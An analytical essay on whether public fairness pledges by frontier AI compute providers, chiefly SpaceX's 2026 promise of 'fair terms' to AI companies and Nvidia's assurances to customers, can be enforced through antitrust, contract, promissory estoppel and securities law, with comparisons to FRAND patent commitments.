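# Making Voluntary Fairness Pledges by Frontier Compute Providers Enforceable

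## Who sells frontier compute and what a fairness pledge promises

Compute is the processing capacity, in chips, servers and data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. Frontier compute is the scarce, large-scale capacity that the most capable models need, and only a few companies can supply it. Some of these providers have made fairness pledges, which are public promises to treat every customer fairly, including customers whose models compete with the provider's own. No statute requires a provider to make such a pledge, and one that breaks its pledge may face only bad press unless a customer, a regulator or a court can enforce it.

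The problem is older than AI. For decades, owners of patents that everyone in an industry must use have promised to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, and judges have had to work out what those words require. Compute providers now use similar words about a rather different product.

### The supply chain

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD, describes the AI supply chain from the chip upwards. One firm designs the chip, a manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC fabricates it, and other firms test and package it. Data-centre operators install the chips in racks of servers and supply power and networking. Cloud companies rent out that capacity, and AI developers use it to train models and answer users' requests. Each level often has only a few suppliers, and some companies work at several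 levels.

Nvidia leads among chip designers, but estimates of its share depend on which chips are counted. *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) put its share at about three-fifths of AI computing power. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (财联社, a Chinese news agency, 2026) gave it about 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do this work. The lower figure includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, most of which the higher one probably excludes because for years those two companies kept their chips largely in their own data centres.

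Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in late October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy Google's chips, called TPUs, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Anthropic's stock-market filing showed that roughly $400 billion of its compute commitments were tied to the same chips.

Ownership of the finished capacity is also concentrated. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, equivalent to some five million of Nvidia's H100 chips. It estimated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of these except Meta rent capacity to outsiders. In the wider cloud market, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported shares of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft, 16% for Google, 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba,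 and 3% for SpaceX. Those figures cover every kind of cloud service, so they are only a rough guide to who could host a frontier training run.

Developers are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon.

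Several of these suppliers also compete with the companies they supply. Google trains its Gemini models on the same fleet from which it rents capacity to Anthropic, and it owns a stake in Anthropic. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and trains its own models. Microsoft has an in-house AI division and a large stake in OpenAI. SpaceX, which bought the developer xAI in 2026, builds the Grok models and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *老黄罕见认错！Anthropic市值暴涨10%，万亿巨兽算力却只给英伟达10%* (2026), reported that Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic in 2023 on condition that it run its models on their chips. If that is right, the investment and the supply contract were parts of one deal, and any later pledge of fair terms would have to fit around what the parties had already agreed in private.

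Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of partnerships of this kind in January 2025. According to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, they warned that the deals could affect other companies' access to computing resources and raise the developer's cost of changing supplier. They also noted that a cloud company gains sensitive technical and business information about its partner. If the cloud company trains its own models, it can learn a good deal about a rival from how much computing the rival uses.

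### Four promises that "fair" can contain

A provider that offers "fair terms" may be promising any of four things, and readers of SpaceX's 2026 promise of fair terms for AI companies have to work out which ones it includes.

The most basic fairness pledge is a promise to sell to any qualified AI company, including rivals. A customer can prove a breach fairly easily by producing a refusal letter or an unanswered request. But a provider can keep this promise while quoting a price nobody would accept or a delivery date two years away.

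A promise to charge a reasonable price addresses the seller who turns a customer away by quoting an impossible one, but compute has no obvious benchmark for what is reasonable. 财联社 reports that Nvidia's high-end accelerators sell for about $30,000 each at a profit margin of 75%, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's. A customer could call that price unreasonable, and Nvidia could reply that buyers queue up to pay it. A judge would then have to decide whether "reasonable" refers to the seller's costs, the going rate in a shortage, or the price the chips would fetch if there were enough of them.

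Equal treatment is judged by comparing customers with each other, so it does not require deciding what the right price is. Its effect depends on which customers are compared. If the provider need only treat outside customers alike, it can serve its own laboratory before all of them, a practice that competition lawyers call self-preferencing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Google's compute as split between Google DeepMind, other internal uses and external cloud customers. The first two pay no market price, so an outside customer who asks for "the same terms as DeepMind" has no price to compare with its own. A pledge that covers self-preferencing would have to address delivery dates, priority during outages and access to the newest chips as well as price.

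Continuity is a promise to keep supplying, and it would govern notice periods, renewals and what happens to existing customers when capacity runs short. A developer that loses its servers loses the means to serve its users as well as to do research, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between the two. For a customer already running on a rival's machines, continuity may be worth more than the other three promises together. A general word like "fair" also covers continuity less clearly than the others, since a provider can end a contract on ordinary notice and say that it treated everyone the same.

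### FRAND, hold-up and hold-out

A technical standard, such as Wi-Fi or 4G, lets devices from different makers work together. Engineers from competing companies meet in a standards body and choose the techniques that every compliant device will use, often from several that would have worked. Once manufacturers have built millions of devices around a chosen technique, the owner of the patent on it (a standard-essential patent) can in principle stop anyone from selling a compliant device.

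Suppose the patented technique is worth $1 per phone more than the next best one. Before a standards body chooses it, no manufacturer would pay more than $1 for it. Afterwards, abandoning the standard might cost $20 per phone, so the owner can ask for up to $21. The extra $20 comes from the manufacturer's dependence on the standard, not the merit of the invention, and demanding it is called hold-up. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise FRAND licences before they settle the standard. If an owner declines, the European body ETSI, which wrote the standards for much of mobile telephony, can look for an alternative technology. An owner who agrees gives up the power to refuse licences and gets a royalty on every device in return.

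The promise also tempts manufacturers into hold-out, the opposite of hold-up. A manufacturer can sell phones for years without a licence, knowing that a court will probably order it to pay no more than the royalty it would have owed anyway. The patent owner's main defence is an injunction, a court order to stop sales, but injunctions also make hold-up possible. Much of the litigation, including Huawei v. ZTE and Unwired Planet v. Huawei, concerns who may use them and when.

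Compute, like an essential patent, can make buyers dependent on the supplier. A developer writes its software for particular chips, contracts for capacity years ahead and cannot move a frontier model to another supplier in a week. Once the developer is committed, its supplier could raise the price. China's competition authority evidently saw the similarity. According to the OECD, the authority let Nvidia buy the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included supplying on FRAND terms.

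Compute pledges differ from FRAND commitments at least as much as they resemble them. Any number of manufacturers can use a patent at once, but a chip running one company's training job cannot run another's at the same time. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. In a shortage, a duty to serve one developer may require turning away another, so "non-discriminatory" becomes a rule about rationing. FRAND law offers little guidance on this, because patent licences never had to be rationed.

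Hold-out also works differently, because a cloud company can switch off a customer that does not pay, while a phone maker can infringe a patent without its owner's help. The compute supplier therefore has more power than a patent owner has in licensing. A compute provider's pledge is also harder to treat as a contract, because the provider may simply announce it and receive nothing definite in return, whereas a patent owner makes its promise in exchange for having its patent included in the standard.

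### The rule where no pledge exists

Without a pledge, a provider may usually turn a customer away. The general rule in American law, set out by the Supreme Court in United States v. Colgate (1919), is that a private business may choose whom it deals with so long as it has no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly. The exceptions arise under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation, and they are narrow.

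A refused developer would first have to show that the provider has monopoly power. Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb in the 1945 Alcoa case was that 90% of a market is enough, 60% is doubtful and a third is not enough. The two estimates of Nvidia's share match the first two percentages, so Nvidia and its opponents would dispute which estimate to use. No cloud company comes near the threshold on the figures above.

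Next the developer would need facts like those in Aspen Skiing (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict for Highlands because the larger company had ended a long-standing voluntary arrangement, had turned down sales its own customers wanted, and could offer no convincing business reason, which suggested it was willing to lose money to hurt a rival.

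In Verizon v. Trinko (2004) the Court placed that decision at or near the outer limit of liability. Verizon had allegedly filled competing telephone companies' orders badly to discourage its customers from leaving. But it served those rivals only because a statute required it to, so its reluctance did not show that it was giving up profit to harm them. The Court added that judges are poorly placed to fix the price, quantity and other terms on which competitors must deal. Lower courts have since combined the two rulings into a two-step test, most clearly the Tenth Circuit in Novell v. Microsoft (2013). The plaintiff must first prove an earlier voluntary and presumably profitable relationship, and then that ending it made sense only as a way of harming competition.

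A refusal-to-deal claim by a new AI developer that never had a contract fails at once. A developer that a provider cuts off mid-relationship has a stronger claim. Unlike Verizon's rivals, it can argue that the provider already sells the service to the public, so a refusal to sell at list price looks much like the one in Aspen. But because compute is scarce, a provider that drops a rival can rent the same chips to someone else the next day for as much or more, so it gives up no profit, and lack of capacity is an ordinary business reason for refusing. Large clusters also rarely sell at list price. Companies negotiate each deal individually, which brings back the Court's worry about judges setting terms. A specific pledge would ease that worry somewhat, since the provider would have set the terms itself.

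European law begins with dominance under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which the Court of Justice presumes, in the absence of exceptional circumstances, at a market share of 50%. The leading case on refusal is Bronner (1998). Oscar Bronner published an Austrian newspaper with under 4% of national circulation. A much larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide early-morning home-delivery service and would not carry Bronner's paper. The Court held that such a refusal breaks the law only if all of the following hold:

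1. It is likely to eliminate all competition from the company that asked for access.
2. The owner has no objective justification for it.
3. The service is indispensable to that company's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

Bronner lost because readers could get his paper by post or from kiosks, even if these were worse. It was also not enough that he was too small to afford his own delivery service. He would have had to show that a second service was uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's.

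An AI developer that was refused compute would face the same arguments. If Google refused, the developer could try Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The developer could reply that the rest is already under contract, so it has no real alternatives. That is a serious argument in a shortage, but the provider can point to xAI, which owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX bought the company, as proof that a developer can build its own. The shortage also gives the provider an objective justification for refusing, and security or safety concerns might be another.

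The developer's best hope in Europe is to avoid Bronner's indispensability requirement. In Slovak Telekom (2021) the Court confined the requirement to outright refusals, so a customer who gets access on bad terms need not meet it. In the Android Auto case (2025) the Court dropped it for platforms that their owner had developed for other companies to use, a description that fits cloud services well. The developer would still have to prove dominance. If Amazon, Google or SpaceX turned it away, it would have to persuade the Court that a company with about a quarter of the market, or far less, is dominant. It could probably do so only by defining the market very narrowly, for example as clusters large enough for a frontier training run and available within months.

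## SpaceX's 2026 promise of fair terms for AI companies

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceX had acquired along with xAI. Three months earlier Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had called Anthropic's models "misanthropic and evil". He now wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed.

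Musk then extended the deal into a general promise, in posts quoted in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). He wrote that just as SpaceX launches competitors' satellites "with fair terms and pricing", it would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" to ensure that their AI is good for humanity. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

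Musk explicitly promised access, at least to companies he approves of, and a fair price. He promised equal treatment only by analogy with satellites, and the right to reclaim compute makes continued access less certain. He did not define the right steps or the harm, or say who would judge them. Willison presumed that Musk would decide for himself and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A workable safety condition would need at least a defined harm and a judge who does not run a competing laboratory. It is also unclear whether the reclaim right legally exists. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the companies' press release did not mention it and that it might not be in the contract.

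### The satellite comparison

Musk defined fairness by comparison with SpaceX's launch business, so the best evidence of what he meant is how SpaceX treats rival satellite operators. SpaceX sells internet access through its own Starlink satellites and also launches satellites for Starlink's competitors. In its draft share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX wrote that it had launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023. Most of that mass was Starlink, but the figure still means that rival operators have few other rockets to choose from.

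SpaceX has sold launches to those rivals, which supports Musk's claim about access. OneWeb, a British satellite-internet company, lost access to Russian rockets after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX signed a launch contract with it within weeks. Amazon bought three Falcon 9 launches in 2023 for the network it was building to compete with Starlink, and SpaceX flew them in 2025. SpaceX also launched satellites for AST SpaceMobile, which competes with Starlink in connecting ordinary phones from orbit.

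The evidence on price and terms is thinner. SpaceX publishes a list price for a standard Falcon 9 launch, about $70 million in 2024, but its rivals' contracts are private. Rivals may also have given SpaceX something other than money. Three months after OneWeb signed its launch contract, the two companies told the US communications regulator that they had settled a long dispute over sharing radio spectrum. The timing does not prove that OneWeb made concessions on spectrum in return for launches, but a court applying a "fair terms" promise would want to see both agreements.

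The comparison with satellite launches does not hold for continuity of service. A satellite operator is exposed to SpaceX only until launch day, because SpaceX cannot take back a satellite or raise the price once it is in orbit, whereas an AI developer that rents servers is exposed every month.

### What SpaceX signed

SpaceX signed its first agreement with Anthropic on 3 May, three days before Musk's post, according to a prospectus page quoted in *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026). On 20 May, SpaceX published its application to sell shares, which revealed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either party could leave on 90 days' notice.

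A week later Musk played down the three-year term. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that he described the deal as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp", but might need the capacity back if compute became "super tight". According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he added on 1 June that the deal might end or be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price.

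On the same day, SpaceX's lawyers replied to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, which had asked whether SpaceX should file the Anthropic agreements in full. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends. In the reply, quoted in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the lawyers argued that SpaceX did not depend on Anthropic, because it could easily find other customers in a shortage and because either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". They added that flexibility was one reason SpaceX had negotiated the exit clause. The agreements stayed private, so outsiders cannot check them for a fairness term or a reclaim right.

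On 5 June SpaceX signed a similar contract with Google for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reported that Google could cancel if SpaceX had not supplied the chips by 30 September, after a month's grace. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026). SpaceX's contract with Reflection AI, an American start-up that builds openly downloadable models, has a similar exit clause, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). In September SpaceX's finance chief announced another, unnamed customer at $1.11 billion a month from December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth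 billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

SpaceX has kept its promise of access, at least for large customers, including two, Anthropic and Google, that compete directly with its own Grok models. None of the exit clauses it has made public depends on whether a customer's AI harms humanity, and SpaceX can give notice without a reason.

Anthropic gave its own account on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, in a passage that Cape Fear Advisors quoted. Anthropic and SpaceX had signed and amended several agreements between May and October. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Neither side could cancel during initial periods ending in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, but after that either could cancel with 90 days'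 notice.

The risks are in an amended version of that prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026) analysed in *Anthropic, Amended*. Anthropic wrote that $5.0 billion of its compute in the third quarter came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year terms. It did not name the supplier. It also warned that some providers rely on outside financing, and that if that financing dried up, contracted capacity might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". This warning fits the newer data-centre companies better than SpaceX, but it matters to the SpaceX contracts because Anthropic can only leave SpaceX if the replacement capacity arrives.

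### What the price per chip shows

The fairness of a price is easier to assess when two customers have bought the same thing. The revised SpaceX prospectus, quoted by robonomics in *SpaceX*, put Anthropic's original allocation at about 325,000 Nvidia chips. At $1.25 billion a month, that is $3,846 per chip per month, or about $5.27 an hour. Google's $920 million a month for 110,000 chips is $8,364 per chip per month, or about $11.46 an hour. Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip in a contract signed about a month later.

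The difference between Anthropic's and Google's prices probably isn't discrimination. xAI built Colossus 1 in 2024, before SpaceX bought the company, so some of Anthropic's chips are likely to be older and slower, and the published description of Google's contract does not name the chip model. Anthropic was also the first large customer, and it took capacity that SpaceX was not using. An outsider would need the chip models, delivery dates and service terms before calling either price unfair.

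Nobody can calculate the price per chip in the enlarged Anthropic deal from the public figures, which give the $3.1 billion but no chip count. That sum would rent about 806,000 chips at the price Anthropic paid in June, or about 371,000 at Google's price. Customers could check a pledge of "fair pricing" only if SpaceX published prices for each type of chip, as its launch business comes close to doing with the Falcon 9.

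### What the exit clause is worth

On 8 November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on his podcast that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could use its exit right to cancel and then offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept, he said, according to 凤凰网. He assumed that newly elected Democratic governors would slow the building of data centres. The governor-elect of Texas had campaigned for a pause on approving new ones. Musk replied that the clause worked in both directions, because SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither side should complain about how its bet turned out. He did not mention his promise of fair pricing. Palihapitiya was making a prediction, and there is no report that SpaceX has demanded a higher rent.

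The prediction describes a classic hold-up, and the filed terms allow a rough estimate of its size. If SpaceX doubled the rent, Anthropic would pay an extra $3.1 billion a month. Under the notice terms published in June, SpaceX could have given notice in December 2026 and charged the new rent from March 2027 to May 2029, which comes to $83.7 billion extra over 27 months. The amended agreements don't allow notice that early. Cape Fear Advisors put the earliest exits at early April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May for the other, which leaves 26 months of doubled rent on the first and 24 on the second. The total extra rent can only be given as a range because Anthropic has not published how the $3.1 billion divides between the two agreements.

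| If SpaceX doubles the rent and Anthropic... | Months at double rent | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| stays until May 2029, under the June notice terms | 27 | $83.7 billion |
| stays until May 2029, under the amended terms | 24 to 26 | $74.4 to $80.6 billion |
| moves out at the end of November 2027 | 6 to 8 | $18.6 to $24.8 billion |
| moves out at the end of June 2027 | 1 to 3 | $3.1 to $9.3 billion |

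The first two rows are upper bounds because they assume that Anthropic can't move at all. When it can leave matters far more than the extra months of protection it won by amending the contracts. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the SpaceX contract would not continue past the middle of 2027, according to 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026). If they are right, the last row applies. But Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other compute commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, and that nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027. If that compute arrives late, SpaceX could more easily impose worse terms on Anthropic. Musk said he would gladly take the compute back but thought the opposite might happen, as 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reported.

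SpaceX also has something to lose. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, relayed Bloomberg's finding that Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX is also still buying chips in very large quantities. At the end of November, 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cited an estimate by the bank Nomura that Musk would get 20% to 40% of one leading type of Nvidia server rack in 2027, and described him as hoarding far more compute than he needs and looking for large tenants. SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC in June that Anthropic would be easy to replace, but that looks less certain now.

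Not every price increase would be a hold-up. Suppose that by April 2027 a new tenant would pay $4.5 billion a month for Anthropic's chips, and SpaceX demands $6.2 billion, which is $3.1 billion more than Anthropic pays now. Of that increase, $1.4 billion reflects a tighter market. SpaceX can demand the other $1.7 billion only because Anthropic cannot leave quickly. FRAND law tries to keep the equivalent of this second part out of patent royalties. Musk's phrase "fair terms and pricing" might exclude it too, or might just mean the market price on the day. He has never explained which.

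The exit clause also has some value to Anthropic, although its harshest use is one-sided. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills continue. A contract that Anthropic can drop in 90 days is useful if demand falls.

### Could anyone enforce the post?

A developer that SpaceX refused to supply would first have to show that Musk had made an offer, meaning a proposal definite enough to become a contract once someone accepts it. Companies have occasionally made offers by advertisement. In Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball (1893), the maker of a device for preventing influenza advertised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught the disease, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the device, caught influenza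 and sued. The English Court of Appeal held that the advertisement was an offer to the whole world, which she had accepted by following the instructions.

A federal court in New York reached the opposite result in Leonard v. Pepsico (1999). Pepsi ran a television commercial in which customers could exchange points for prizes, ending with a Harrier fighter jet for seven million points. John Leonard sent in 15 points and a cheque for about $700,000 to buy the rest and claim the jet, which was worth about $23 million. The court dismissed his claim because an advertisement is normally an invitation to do business, and this one left the details to a catalogue and an order form. The judge also held that no reasonable person would have taken the offer of a jet seriously.

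A contract claim based on Musk's post would almost certainly fail. Musk was not joking, so Leonard's reasoning about jokes does not apply, but its definiteness rule does. Carlill knew exactly what to do and what she would get. A developer reading Musk's post would not know how many chips SpaceX was offering, of what type, for how long or at what price. There is also nothing the developer could do to accept, since SpaceX decides who is taking "the right steps". American courts can sometimes fill in a reasonable price when two parties clearly meant to be bound and left the price open, but they would have to find an agreement first.

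Promissory estoppel is more promising because it does not need a complete bargain. The claimant must show that there was a promise, that the promisor should have expected people to act on it, and that the claimant reasonably did so and suffered for it. The leading case in Texas, SpaceX's home state, fits the situation rather well. In Wheeler v. White (1965), White had promised to find or provide a loan for a new commercial building and urged Wheeler to knock down the old one. Wheeler did, and White then backed out. The agreement was too vague to be a contract, but the Texas Supreme Court held that Wheeler could recover what he had lost by relying on the promise, though not the profits the new building would have earned. By the same reasoning, a developer that had turned down capacity elsewhere because of Musk's post might recover its losses from that decision, but it would not get the compute.

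Anthropic could not say that the post induced it to sign in May, since it had already signed. But it later amended the agreements, raising its commitment from about $45 billion to as much as $120.5 billion, and by then Musk had made a more personal promise. On 10 July, an X user suggested that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its compute. Musk replied that he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", and mentioned Tesla's patents, its open charging network and SpaceX's launches for rival satellite systems, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* (2026). That sounds much more like a promise of continuity to a particular customer than anything he wrote in May.

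Even so, SpaceX would have strong answers. Musk had also said twice in public that he might want the compute back and that a renewal might cost more. SpaceX's lawyers had told the SEC that either party could leave without contractual consequences, which is hard to reconcile with a binding duty to treat Anthropic fairly when the agreement ends. A court would ask why a company with Anthropic's lawyers relied on posts when it could have asked for a clause. Anthropic did get the later and longer period in which SpaceX cannot cancel put in writing.

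A whole-agreement clause would probably defeat the argument. Large commercial contracts usually contain one, in which the parties accept that the document is their entire agreement and replaces anything they said before. Courts then refuse to add earlier promises to the written terms, so such a clause in an October amendment would exclude the May and July posts. Most courts also reject promissory estoppel when a written contract already covers the subject, and the exit clause covers leaving. That would leave Anthropic one narrow option, a fraud claim. In Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential (2011), the Texas Supreme Court held that a standard whole-agreement clause does not by itself block a claim that one side lied to get the other to sign. Anthropic would have to prove that Musk did not intend to keep his promise when he made it, which is much harder than proving that he later changed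 his mind.

The clause would also remove the reclaim right. If the post is not part of the contract, SpaceX cannot use it to take back servers immediately because it dislikes what Claude has done. It would have to wait out the 90 days. A customer might prefer this to having the whole post enforced.

Investors might also sue. American securities law forbids false or misleading statements that matter to people buying or selling shares, including statements on social media. In 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued, and he and Tesla paid $20 million each to settle. Shareholders also sued over the post, but a jury cleared him in 2023. "Fair terms and pricing" would make a weaker case than "funding secured", because courts usually treat a company's vague praise of its own conduct as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on.

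Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Is Already Preparing to Evict Anthropic From SpaceX's Data Center* contrasted Musk's short lease to Anthropic with the prospectus, which seemed to fix the deal for three years. But SpaceX had disclosed the 90-day exit in the same passage, so an investor who read it would have seen the risk that the lease could end early.

Damages from a securities suit would go to SpaceX's shareholders rather than to the developer harmed by a broken pledge. If SpaceX broke its pledge by doubling the developer's rent, its revenue would rise and its shareholders might be pleased. They could claim only if the share price fell when the truth came out. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive promises on behalf of people other than shareholders, and it has done so over broken patent pledges.

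### Contreras's market-reliance theory

Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, proposed a way around the reliance problem in *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015). The paper concerns companies that publicly promise to license their patents fairly, or not to enforce them. Promissory estoppel handles such one-sided announcements better than contract law does, but it requires each claimant to prove that it knew of the pledge and acted on it. An engineer who adopts a technology because the rest of the industry is adopting it may never have read the pledge, even though the pledge influenced the choice.

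Contreras borrowed his solution from securities law. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the US Supreme Court let shareholders sue over false statements they had never read. The Court reasoned that the share price reflects public information, so anyone who buys at that price relies on the information indirectly. Courts therefore presume reliance unless the company proves otherwise. Contreras proposes that courts likewise presume that the market relied on a public pledge. A manufacturer could then enforce the pledge without evidence of reliance, such as an e-mail citing it.

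The argument for holding a company to its pledge is that the company has already benefited from making it. It promises openness so that others will build on its technology, and it should not be able to withdraw the promise once they have. SpaceX benefited in a similar way. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) noted that the Anthropic deal turned idle compute into revenue just before SpaceX sold shares, and a reputation for treating rivals fairly helps a new cloud business find customers.

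I do not think the theory carries over easily to compute, though. The presumption makes sense when thousands of manufacturers adopt a standard without talking to the patent owner. SpaceX has announced only a handful of large customers, and each one negotiated its own contract. If a court presumed reliance, SpaceX could rebut the presumption by producing the exit clause that the customer signed. The theory would be more useful to a small developer that had built its plans around renting from SpaceX but never negotiated. A judge would still have to work out what "fair" meant. Some companies would also make no pledges if pledges were enforceable, a drawback of Contreras's approach that has to be weighed against the benefit of pledges people can trust.

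### Tesla's patent pledge

Musk has made a public pledge to competitors before, and Tesla later put it into much better legal form. In June 2014 he announced on Tesla's blog that the company would not start patent lawsuits against anyone who wanted to use its technology "in good faith". On its own, that phrase is about as vague as "the right steps". A rival car maker could not have known whether criticising Tesla, or outselling it, would count as bad faith.

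Tesla then published a legal version of the pledge that defined "good faith" by conduct. A company acts in good faith as long as it does not assert intellectual property against Tesla, assert patents against others over electric vehicles, challenge Tesla's patents, sell knock-offs of Tesla's products, or help anyone else do these things. Tesla described the pledge as irrevocable and legally binding, and promised to transfer its patents only to buyers who would make the same pledge.

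A car maker that uses Tesla's patents gives up the right to sue Tesla over its own, which could be a bad deal for a company with many patents. But it can read the list of conditions and tell whether it meets them, and a judge could apply most of them without relying on Musk's opinion. SpaceX has published no comparable list for "actions that harm humanity".

Even with better drafting, a pledge about servers would differ from a pledge about patents in what happens while a court considers the case. If Tesla broke its patent pledge and sued another car maker, that company would keep making cars during the lawsuit, but a customer that SpaceX cut off would have 90 days to persuade a judge to keep the servers running.

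## Nvidia's promises to customers and to merger regulators

Nvidia, which makes the chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google, has promised fair treatment on three occasions. In 2025 a spokesperson assured customers, through a journalist, that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI would not change how it treated them. In 2020 Nvidia gave China's competition authority written commitments so that it could buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. These were the only promises of the three that became legally binding. From 2020 to 2022 Nvidia told chip makers and regulators that it would keep Arm, a British chip designer it wanted to buy, open to everyone.

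### "Every customer a top priority"

On 22 September 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI. OpenAI would build data centres with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as each gigawatt went into service. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt, told Godoy of Reuters that the stake would give Nvidia a reason to refuse chips to OpenAI's competitors or to sell to them on worse terms. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company would "make every customer a top priority", whether or not it owned a stake in it.

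Nobody can keep that promise literally in a shortage, because supplying one customer first means supplying another later. A court could test the part about ownership, which says that Nvidia will not move a customer up the queue because it holds shares in that customer. To prove a breach of this promise of equal treatment, a rival of OpenAI would need to see the prices and delivery dates Nvidia gave OpenAI, which are in confidential contracts.

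The rival would also need a legal claim, and the remark is an even weaker basis for one than Musk's posts were, because it was one sentence in a news story and named no quantity, price or product. Nvidia also seems not to treat its announcements as binding. Its press release about the $100 billion investment ended with a notice that forward-looking statements "are not guarantees of future performance". In February 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was 'never a commitment'* (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had described the investment that way. If Nvidia did not consider itself bound by a signed letter that named a figure, it is unlikely to consider itself bound by a spokesperson's reassurance.

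It is also unclear who counts as a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies. These companies often buy it from server makers such as Dell, which buy the chips from Nvidia. Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told two committees of the US House of Representatives in December 2026 that Nvidia usually knows who buys from the server makers but finds it much harder to see who rents from the cloud companies, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). The developers that favouritism towards OpenAI would hurt most may therefore not be Nvidia's customers.

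The US Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 forbids sellers from charging competing buyers different prices for the same goods where this may harm competition, and an injured buyer can claim three times its loss. Chips are goods, so the Act could apply if Nvidia charged one cloud company more than its competitor for the same chip. But Nvidia could defend the lower price by showing that the larger order cost less to supply, or that it was matching another seller's offer. The Act also concerns price, so it would do little for a buyer that paid the same as OpenAI's suppliers but got its chips nine months later.

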